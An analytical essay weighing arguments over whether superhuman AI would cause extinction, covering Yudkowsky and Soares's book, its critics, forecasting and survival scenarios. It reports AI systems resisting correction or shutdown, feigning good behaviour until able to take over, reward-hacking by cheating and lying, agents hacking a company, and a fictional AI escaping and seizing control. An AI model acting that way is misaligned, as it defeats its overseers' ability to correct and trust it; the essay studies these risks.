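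Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, from economics, shows that even someone who is better than you at everything can gain from trading with you. This seems to offer some hope, but the stronger party may gain more by taking your things, as MIRI points out, and people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that AI will have the kind of goals the argument requires. They expect a model to learn a collection of habits triggered by different situations, which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit and picks the plan with the lowest chance. If it searched through more and more plans, they think it would end up telling staff to keep cleaning the operating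 theatre and never operate, rather than blackmailing the management. That seems right, but no hospital would keep using such a system, so its developers would continue training it until patients got their surgery. For a project lasting months, developers would have to reward the persistence that worries MIRI.

This premise is weaker on how much an AI would need to care about people for them to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares write that caring "in exactly the right way" is a narrow target. That is true if the aim is a wonderful future, but bare survival might take less. An AI that cared about people slightly, or in a distorted way, might keep them alive without letting them decide anything. That disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but not the extinction Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their book's title.

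### Eight purple whales

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good future with superintelligence is too specific an outcome to expect unless the main forces steering the world are trying to bring it about. They are responding to readers who sometimes tell them that the chance of catastrophe must be somewhere in the middle, since there are hopeful stories about AI as well as grim ones. Their example is a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Someone could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but nobody would then put the chance at a half. Yudkowsky and Soares think that every hopeful story about superintelligence similarly picks one narrow path and ignores the rest.

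They are right that nobody can get a probability by counting stories. The step from whales to AI is harder because it involves counting possible goals. The argument is that if most of the goals an AI could have are bad for people, a given AI will probably have a bad one. MIRI makes the same point by comparing goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But every ticket in a fair lottery is equally likely to win, and nobody has shown that anything similar is true of goals.

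*Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Take a circle and draw an equilateral triangle inside it with its corners on the circle. Now draw a straight line across the circle at random, from edge to edge. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three answers:

- Choose two random points on the edge and join them. If the triangle has a corner at the first point, the line is longer than a side when the second point falls in the opposite third of the edge. The probability is 1/3.
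- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles. The line is longer when the point is in the half nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the middle of the line. The line is longer when the point falls in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

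All three methods treat the possibilities evenly and none is more correct than the others, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says how to draw the line. "Most possible goals" is similarly undefined without an account of how training picks a goal.

Counting can also give badly wrong answers about neural networks, as Belrose and Pope show with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, the number of ways to assign sums to pairs has about 430 million digits. Among the assignments that get all 992 examples right, the share that also get at least half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Anyone relying on the count would have been almost certain that the network would fail on new pairs, yet it could add numbers it had never seen. Bad solutions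 do exist, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such solutions but arrived at one that was right 98.5% of the time.

So training selects very strongly among the solutions that fit the data, and counting those solutions is a poor guide to which one it will find. That doesn't show that training selects for the motives developers want. New examples can soon expose a network that has learned the wrong rule, but if Christiano is right about how a capable AI would behave in training, an AI that honestly cooperates and one that patiently pretends to could fit every example equally well.

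One commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected that goals friendly to humans would be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any sensible way of counting. The paper's author replied that almost none of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs. Nobody really knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill people. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but thinks it is weaker the less the way of counting has to do with how developers train AI.

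Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in their own parable, where they say that eight purple whales are unlikely *unless* something is steering towards them. AI developers are steering, however badly. A suspension bridge is a very specific arrangement of steel, and engineers build them all the time. The parable therefore doesn't support the premise about control. Developers will probably miss a narrow target if they have very little control, but its narrowness matters much less if they have a good deal.

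### Whether it could win

The book compares a war between humanity and a superintelligence to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army. MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at ten thousand times human speed and do about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to calculate a great deal and test very little, as designers of space probes do. It also expects them to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small things work faster. They could prepare many attacks at once, of which only one would need to succeed.

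Intelligence does not automatically turn into power. People ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours, but cavalry would have easily defeated them. The difference came from tools, knowledge and institutions that took hundreds of generations to develop. Kraus uses this point to criticize the book's long story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. People could have obstructed Sable at each stage. The company and the laboratories could have had better security. Researchers could have become alarmed when Sable began thinking in a language they couldn't read, and cheap AI monitors could have searched its messages for signs of plotting. Kraus also doubts that an AI only moderately better than humans could easily invent microscopic self-replicating factories, as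 Sable does.

Such precautions might well stop an AI that was slightly more capable than people. A far more capable AI could foresee many of them, and people would have to keep all of them working because it would need to find only one gap. It would also start with everything people have written and built, and companies are connecting AI to more of it every month.

Christiano agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere, there would be very little chance of humanity keeping meaningful control. But he finds it implausible that a single machine would hide its abilities and then spring nanotechnology on an unprepared world. He argues that developers are always training AI to do impressive things, so training would weed out systems that held back, and somewhat weaker systems would already have done somewhat less impressive things. By the time an AI could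 defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs would either have transformed research or have killed people "in more boring ways".

Kraus points out that there could also be billions of capable AI agents by then, and some might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this. Once again, the answer depends on how much control developers have.

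### One chance to get it right

Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by watching them fail and then fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will stop working once an AI is capable of killing everyone. Developers can study and change a weaker AI, but whatever they have done to align it must already work by the time it becomes that capable. MIRI argues that the AI would also resist correction, because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if nobody changes the goal or switches the system off. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects may show up only when it is too far away to repair.

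The usual answer is that there will be no such point, because AI will improve gradually. Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AI will spend time in that middle range and that people will be able to spot and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks and recover, to drastic measures against superintelligence. They warn that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that if you tried to enslave a brood of dragons, it would hardly matter how fast they grew, because they would kill you once they matured. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows what dragons would do, because dragons don't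 exist.

Gradual progress would help, because developers would have more to study and more time to study it. But at some stage they would still be relying on methods they had tested only on AI too weak to take over. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked before will probably work again, provided the AI isn't pretending to be safe. An AI that was waiting for a chance to take over could behave well until it had one, just as a clerk who planned to rob the vault could handle the petty cash honestly for ten years to be trusted with it.

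Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models that go wrong in the relevant ways, including models that deceive their makers, and learn from those. Christiano also expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too, and in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares deny that checking is easier in alignment, because they say people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

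However, Christiano expects that companies will be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years or even months. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that steady improvement could give way to a jump if developers find a way to generate much better training data, as game-playing programs do by playing against themselves.

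The book's story depends on people staying careless to the end. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus, writing in 2025, called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Yet its developers do no real safety tests, and no country has meaningful rules. Kraus thought it seriously implausible that the world would still be so careless once AI was that good. METR's study at Anthropic slightly supports Kraus's view, because outsiders were examining a leading company's internal data before superhuman AI had arrived. But a company could be examined this way and still not know how to align the AI it was building.

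### Where the certainty comes from

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* describes whether reasoning like this succeeds as a quantitative question that depends on how different the AI's goals are, how much smarter it is and how easily it could do damage. The same approach can be applied to the claim in the book's title. The title begins with "if", so the first premise drops out. The chance that the other four all hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. For that chance to be 90%, the four probabilities must average about 97%. With made-up probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 60%, it would be about 20%. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist, Kevin Roose, that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. That estimate has no "if" in it, so the probabilities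 of all five premises would have to average about 99.9%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a danger look too small. People tend to give each step a modest probability without supposing that the earlier steps have happened, so the product shrinks each time someone splits a step in two. In this case, though, people disagree mostly about two of the steps.

If an AI is far more capable than all of humanity and has no concern for people, it is hard to see why it would leave them room or how they would stop it. The title's certainty therefore depends mainly on the second and fifth premises, about control and correction, where the case supports a serious risk but not near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that developers don't understand or precisely control what they are making, but this doesn't establish that the result will almost certainly be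 indifferent to humans. They also show that developers will at some stage have to rely on methods they couldn't fully test, without showing that methods which worked just before that stage will almost always fail just after it. Christiano thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He gives little weight to MIRI's own failures as evidence of its difficulty, because society has put very little effort into the problem and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

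The first premise doesn't affect whether the title of *If Anyone Builds It* is true, but if the premise were false, nobody would need to worry. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in their conclusion, but they write in the book that even someone who was only fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

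## When being unworried is complacent

Yudkowsky and Soares think most people are far too calm about superhuman AI. Some of those calm people have examined the reasons for worry and concluded that the danger is small. They may be mistaken, but they aren't complacent, because complacency means being unworried without having examined those reasons. Two people can therefore both put the risk at 1% when only one of them is complacent.

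A simple test for complacency is to ask which step of the argument the calm person rejects. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, asks this about a deliberately modest version: superhuman AI will come eventually and could come within a decade, nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, and people shouldn't neglect a risk like that. When other philosophers dismiss the danger, Chappell often can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Someone who has examined the question can say which of these they believe, and usually what would change their mind. Someone who only says "That's science fiction" hasn't rejected any particular step.

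### Hard cases

Someone who studies the arguments for weeks and still puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1% isn't complacent. One group of sceptical forecasters gave a median of 0.12% after weeks of debate with worried experts. Such a figure isn't hard to reach. Someone who gives each of the pessimists' five premises a 25% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, will arrive at about 0.1%.

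But she may have forgotten the chance that her reasoning is wrong. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell, 2025) draws on a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and colleagues about tiny estimates of this kind. When an argument gives disaster a very low probability, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much higher. If she allows a 5% chance that she has got something important wrong, and thinks the risk would be 10% in that case, her total rises to about 0.6%. A pessimist who puts the risk at 99.5% should also allow for mistakes.

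A man who puts the risk at 20% and changes nothing in his life is harder to judge. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi writes of forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he calls it a realistic, if unlikely, possibility that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027, yet he opened *AI #195* by saying he was probably on a flight to Las Vegas for a few days off. People's holidays are poor evidence of what they believe, and an ordinary person can do very little to protect his family from extinction.

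It would be more revealing to ask the man whether he supports anything that would cost him little, such as a small tax to pay for safety research. He might have a reason to oppose it, such as thinking the research wouldn't work. If he opposes it without a reason, he has probably picked up the number without taking in what it means. This can happen even to specialists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for years, writes that many people he met in the field accepted the danger intellectually but still expected, at a gut level, that life would go on as normal, as he did himself for a long time.

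Other people leave the question to experts and find that the experts disagree. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, declined for this reason to judge whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Outsiders can sensibly decline to judge, but the disagreement doesn't justify calm. If half the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 20%, somebody who trusts them all equally should put it at about 10%. If she feels safe because they disagree, she is deferring only to the ones who say 1%. Ethics Unwrapped avoided this mistake, since it still called the rush to build superintelligence reckless.

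One commenter on Chappell's essay doubts that anybody should defer to experts here, pointing out that many more professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of AGI. Another replied that AGI, unlike religious claims, requires nothing supernatural, and that some of the people predicting it have made striking advances in the science. The second commenter has the stronger argument. But being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, which is a reason to treat the 10% as uncertain, though not to replace it with zero.

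### What the usual reasons for calm would have to show

Many people are calm because they think superhuman AI is far off. Their calm is justified only if they can be confident of that, and also that no useful preparation has to start early. Recent experience should make them less confident. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters most of all. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

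Forecasters haven't always done so badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one large miss, on the hacking test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

The history of computing provides a better case for "far off." Another commenter on Chappell's essay recalls that in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do. The design must have looked like astonishing progress, but nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer until 1945. Chappell replies that Lovelace should still have thought rapid progress more likely in her decade than in most others, while being perhaps 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle. A similar attitude today would leave a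 1% chance of superhuman AI arriving soon, which is enough for his argument.

Humanity has coped with everything so far, although it avoided nuclear war partly by luck. Because humans have lasted hundreds of thousands of years, their natural risk of extinction each century is probably small, but in that time they have never faced superhuman machines. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests, more carefully, that AI might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that people might adapt to it as they adapted to electricity and the internet.

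Humanity's record of coping with disasters is reassuring about AI only if somebody can show that people would survive the first serious failure and be able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the *Titanic* and Chernobyl as examples of disasters that people struggled to believe in even after they had begun. Both also show humanity coping, because the survivors made ships and reactors safer, but an extinction would leave nobody to do that.

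Predictions of doom have a poor reputation, and recent ones have made it worse. Garrison Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* reports that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said the doomers had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said much the same about the idea that AGI was imminent. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters then postponed their date for superintelligence to 2034, though they moved their forecasts sharply earlier again in November.

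A missed date is a good reason to trust the forecaster less about dates, but it is weak evidence about what superhuman AI would do. A critic still has to show that the reasons for expecting harm are wrong. The track record of extinction predictions is also bound to look bad, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Waiting for experts to agree makes sense if they will probably agree soon and precautions will still work by then. A doctor can order a second scan before operating because the tumour won't grow much in a week. Hinton thinks the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He may be too pessimistic, but anyone who recommends waiting has to explain why there is more time, especially since AI companies are continuing development in the meantime.

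Companies may build AI even if their leaders believe it might kill everyone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, which his own company was trying to build. Christiano (2026), who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

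People can believe such things and keep building if they expect a less careful rival to take their place. Ethics Unwrapped also cites money, the fear of missing out and a reluctance to abandon projects that have already cost billions. The builders' fears could still be mistaken, and warning people how powerful your product will be is good advertising. But the builders would probably continue whether or not they were afraid, so their continuing is weak evidence that they think it is safe.

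Finally, there is no direct evidence that superhuman AI would kill people, and there can't be any until somebody builds it. Missing evidence counts against a claim only when we would expect to have it by now if the claim were true. One of Chappell's commenters complains that even a forecast of AGI within a decade is unfalsifiable, because someone who had said 60% could still think the figure had been right after ten years without AGI. But those ten years would be some evidence against the 60% forecast, because someone who had said almost zero would have considered them 2.5 times as probable (1 ÷ 0.4). If the forecast had been 2% instead of 60%, the ratio would be only 1.02, so the complaint is nearly correct about small probabilities.

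We might expect to see weaker systems behave badly in advance, and researchers have now seen a good deal of this. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the OpenAI agents that hacked into the AI company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. Those are big exceptions, but anyone who is calm because they see no evidence of danger now has to explain why this behaviour doesn't count as evidence.

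### Carlsmith's bound

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) begins with a familiar pattern in which people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried after trying a new, better model. That is reasonable if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much, but if they had, they should have been worried already.

The probability you assign to something today should equal the average of the probabilities you might assign to it later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If that average is higher than your current estimate, you already have a reason to raise your estimate.

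You can still predict which way your credence will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream you will find out whether there is a waterfall, though not how big it is. So you should be 80% confident that your estimate will soon rise to 10%. The 20% chance that it will fall to zero keeps the average at 8%.

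The rule limits how much more worried you can expect to become. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures for a woman who now puts the risk at 1%. If she were at 10% or higher in eleven of them, her average would be at least 1.1% even if she were at zero in all the others. That is more than 1%, so she can be at 10% or higher in ten of them at most. In general:

chance of ever reaching a higher credence ≤ present credence ÷ higher credence

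Someone who puts the risk of doom at 1% should therefore give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%, and at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

Suppose someone dismissed the danger in 2020, giving it 0.1%, and puts it at 5% in December 2026. In 2020 she should have been at least 98% sure that her estimate would never reach 5%. Suppose also that in 2020 she would have given a 10% chance to AI getting this good and leading scientists getting this worried, and would have agreed that the combination should take her to 5%. That possibility alone should have put her at 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05), five times the figure she gave, even if nobody could have foreseen that it would happen. Either she would have given these events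 much less than a 10% chance, or she is overreacting now, or her 0.1% was never a considered estimate. Many researchers were surprised, as the forecast of 2054 for mathematics shows, so we can't assume that everyone who has changed their mind was complacent.

Someone whose estimate has stayed at 0.1% should ask herself the same kind of question about the future. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who won't take the risk seriously until it appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If she sees a 10% chance of that, and it would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%.

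Carlsmith thinks such mistakes come from feeling too little about things that are far away. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that some future model will be frighteningly clever. From a distance, you put the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if you would say 50% once you were using the frightening model, your estimate today should be 42%. He compares this to young men who go off to war knowing that trenches are unpleasant. In 2021 he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5% and that of the relevant kind of advanced AI at 65%, which implied that, faced with such machines, he would be about 92% sure of being safe. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate of doom.

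Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, is a more recent example. A year earlier his estimate was 3.38%, and he should then have given less than a 20% chance that it would rise to 17.42%. Robins attributes most of the increase to a faulty method that had shrunk his earlier figure by more than a factor of ten. Well-informed people make the same mistake about dates. When METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to expect superhuman AI researchers sooner, Zvi asked what they had expected such a report to show, and told them they should have made many of these changes months earlier.

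The bound assumes that your later self will judge better than you do now. A man with a phobia of flying knows that he will think a crash more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate today because of that. Carlsmith also warns against taking very small numbers too seriously. A reasonable person asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40, without having learned anything. People who discover that their old estimate was much too low should say "oops" and raise it, rather than keep the new figure low to look consistent.

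### What a small probability is worth paying for

Even a carefully considered low estimate may justify expensive precautions. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and precautions costing the world $1 trillion would reduce it to 0.9%. Even counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the expected number of deaths would fall by 8 million (0.001 × 8 billion), at a cost of $125,000 per life. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million. If someone else put the chance at 0.1% and thought the same precautions would cut it by a tenth, the cost would be $1.25 million per life, still far below the regulators' figure.

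Chappell thinks a 1% chance that the next decade brings technology humanity might not survive is plenty to justify urgent research and precautions. *X-Risk Agnosticism* argues that society should spend something on preventing global catastrophes unless it can put their probability below about one in a million. People wear seat belts even though driving 500 miles carries only about that risk of death. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6% and disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that it is nearly certain. But he calls the situation dire and encourages readers to take jobs in alignment, as quoted in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

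The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that spending a trillion dollars would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%. One of Chappell's commenters argues that AI safety already gets a great deal of money, and that researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists. If so, the extra trillion dollars might not reduce the risk at all, however large the risk is. Precautions can also do harm. If slowing AI down delayed medical advances that would have saved more than 8 million lives, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

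A more general objection is that the same reasoning would justify alarm about anything. The philosopher David Thorstad raises it in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), comparing such arguments to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, but one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad imagines a dictator named Carol who will torture every living thing for a very long time. The stakes would be enormous, but nobody should spend money on stopping her. He argues that most dramatic claims about the future deserve extremely low probabilities, and that anyone who assigns one of them a probability of 1% needs evidence to justify it.

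In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas use the name recklessness for the attitude that worries him. On this view, however good a guaranteed benefit is and however tiny the chance of a prize, the gamble is better if the prize is large enough. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* describes a rule of thumb against recklessness, which is to suspect a mistake whenever an argument reaches a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical. Many people would rather save one life for certain than take a 1% chance of saving a thousand, though the gamble saves ten on average. A reader of *On expected utility, part 2* suspects that they don't believe the 1% figure.

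Thorstad's objection is strong against arguments that multiply a one-in-a-trillion chance by an astronomical number of future people. It is much weaker against the example above, which uses a probability of 1% and counts only people alive today. Nobody is trying to build Carol, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superhuman AI, and the median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Chappell complains that Thorstad treats his starting assumptions as the default and makes everyone else argue against them. But Thorstad is right that high stakes can't justify the 1% figure, which has to come from arguments about AI itself.

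### Whether the worried have misled themselves

Sempere wrote his essay in January 2023, partly in reaction to ideas he had absorbed from the community around MIRI between 2016 and 2019. He distrusts long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. His example is the argument that taxing the value of land distorts no economic decisions, because nobody can make more land. This argument has persuaded many people, but somebody has to measure the land's value, and that can introduce inefficiency.

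Sempere thinks much of the early reasoning about AI is similarly fragile. It seems to have been based on something like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, or a far stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. Language models are quite different, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be dangerous but doubts that we can infer much from this about the next ten or thirty years, when the same dangers may first appear in milder forms.

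He also thinks the argument looks stronger than it is because of who takes part. People who think it is nonsense rarely spend years writing a careful rebuttal, so the people who stay in the debate are the ones who found it convincing. They end up with an answer to every common objection, as Christian apologists do, whether or not they are right. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters pointed out that defenders of evolution have a similar stock of answers to creationists, so having one doesn't show that a view is false, but winning most of the arguments is still weak evidence that it is true.

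Social pressure makes this worse. Sempere noticed that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the movement's leaders live. He also took part in a rationality camp for young people and came to think that isolating anyone from normal life makes them receptive to strange ideas, true or false. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which organised the camp until 2019, later wrote that it had always "fetishized the end of the world".

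All this is a good reason to give little weight to agreement within that community, but a weaker reason to discount METR's measurements, the attack on Hugging Face or the fears of Hinton and Bengio, who made their careers elsewhere. Selection also affects the unworried side, since people who are terrified of superhuman AI are less likely to take jobs building it. The woman who rejected the argument in five minutes may have been right without knowing why.

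After allowing for all these doubts, Sempere still put the chance of doom at about 10%. He thought estimates of 70% or 80% were probably wrong, but that the difference mattered little in practice. The difference did make him somewhat keener on bunkers, which might also help against dangers nobody has thought of.

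## Why surviving by luck is not a plan

Anyone who puts the chance of doom at 10% expects humanity to survive, but the figure doesn't show why. Superhuman AI might prove impossible to build, researchers might work out how to make it safe, or every AI that tried to kill people might happen to fail. A forecaster could arrive at 10% by counting on any of these outcomes, but people can work towards only some of them.

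Luck here means a good outcome that nobody's actions made likely. A man who crosses a motorway blindfolded and reaches the other side has been lucky. At three in the morning he might have had a 95% chance of making it, so a lucky outcome needn't be improbable. A footbridge would be a robust way to cross, because he would get over safely even if he were drunk, tired and distracted. Luck is also different from skill under uncertainty. If a surgeon performs an operation that works 60% of the time on a patient who would otherwise die, the outcome still depends partly on chance, but the surgeon has made survival much more likely.

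### Four survival stories

A survival story is an account of how humanity avoids destruction by AI that identifies which step in the argument for doom fails. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce that argument to two steps: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. AI won't become that powerful if the science is too hard or if humanity bans the research. If AI does become that powerful, people may still survive because its goals give it no reason to destroy them, or because they can reliably catch and disable any AI that wants to. Cappelen and colleagues ask what would keep humanity alive for a few thousand years, a much stricter test than surviving the next few decades.

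Nobody is working to bring about a technical barrier to AI progress. Some people expect one because they doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan, or because developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that such problems matter more over decades than over millennia. The barrier would also have to come early, because millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be enough to destroy humanity if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons. No barrier is in sight yet. AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and METR has found progress at Anthropic speeding up. It is fine to rely on something nobody controls if it is nearly certain, as the sunrise is, but a technical barrier is far less certain.

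People are working for a ban. MIRI (2024), which had been mainly a research institute, said that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than research. Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles to a ban. Governments don't agree that AI could destroy humanity, and both they and the companies have much to gain from more capable systems. Even if they all agreed, each developer would keep the profits it made by continuing while everyone shared the risk, and each would worry that its rivals wouldn't stop. AI will also get harder to give up as people build it into their work and private lives.

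A ban would also need to define clearly what it prohibits. A rule that allows today's systems but nothing more powerful is hard to define, while a rule against all machine learning would be clearer but give up far more. Governments could enforce a ban through a treaty like the one on chemical weapons or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need. Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of their examples of people turning away from a technology after an accident has lasted a thousand years. But even a fifty-year ban would be useful, because it would allow a great deal of alignment research.

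People can work toward AI whose goals are compatible with human survival, but they are also partly hoping for it. Cappelen and colleagues note that survival doesn't require AI to love people or to be especially moral. It might care only about mathematics, or leave to explore space. However, companies want AI workers that will advance one firm's interests against another's, which already sets AI against some people. Whatever its goals, an AI would need scarce resources and might resist human control. And if an indifferent AI did leave for space, its developers would build another that they could use, and that one would have to be harmless too.

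Alignment researchers are trying to give AI the goals its developers intend. Nobody is trying to build AI that ignores people, since it would have no customers. Some cases fall between planning and luck. Suppose a company trains an AI to be friendly and succeeds, but has no way of telling whether the training worked. Its efforts probably helped, but I wouldn't call them a plan, because the company took a risk of unknown size.

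This story also depends on a broad definition of survival. Cappelen and colleagues count futures as survival even if AI rules the Earth and people live in something like a wildlife refuge. Anyone who counts such disempowerment as a catastrophe should give this story a lower chance.

Many researchers and companies are developing ways to oversee AI, including monitors, lie detectors and shutdown switches. Cappelen and colleagues object that these safeguards all depend on something that can fail, such as an operator who gets tired or a switch that jams. Small risks build up over thousands of years, so the safeguards would have to be almost perfect. Using AI to improve them would help, but AI could still gain a dangerous new ability before anyone had a defence against it. Success may also be dangerous, because developers will go on making AI more powerful as long as it stays safe.

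A few other survival stories depend entirely on luck. God or aliens might step in, or hostile AIs might keep one another in check for ever. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a story in which powerful AIs repeatedly try to destroy humanity but something happens to go wrong every time. They add that such luck becomes less likely to hold the longer it is needed.

### How the odds multiply

Cappelen and colleagues compare their four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard model in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, but an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Similarly, humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If the stories are independent and each has a 90% chance of failing, multiplying the four chances gives about a 66% chance of doom. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is about 6%.

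The table gives some of their examples. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

| Imaginary forecaster | Technical barrier | Ban | Compatible goals | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
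| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These numbers are useful for checking whether someone's views are consistent, but they are made up, so they aren't evidence about the actual risk. A woman who gives an 80% chance that either a barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful leaves a 20% chance that neither will. To keep her estimate of doom below 5%, she has to be more than 75% confident that compatible goals or oversight would then save humanity. She may have good reasons for that confidence, but her low estimate depends on it.

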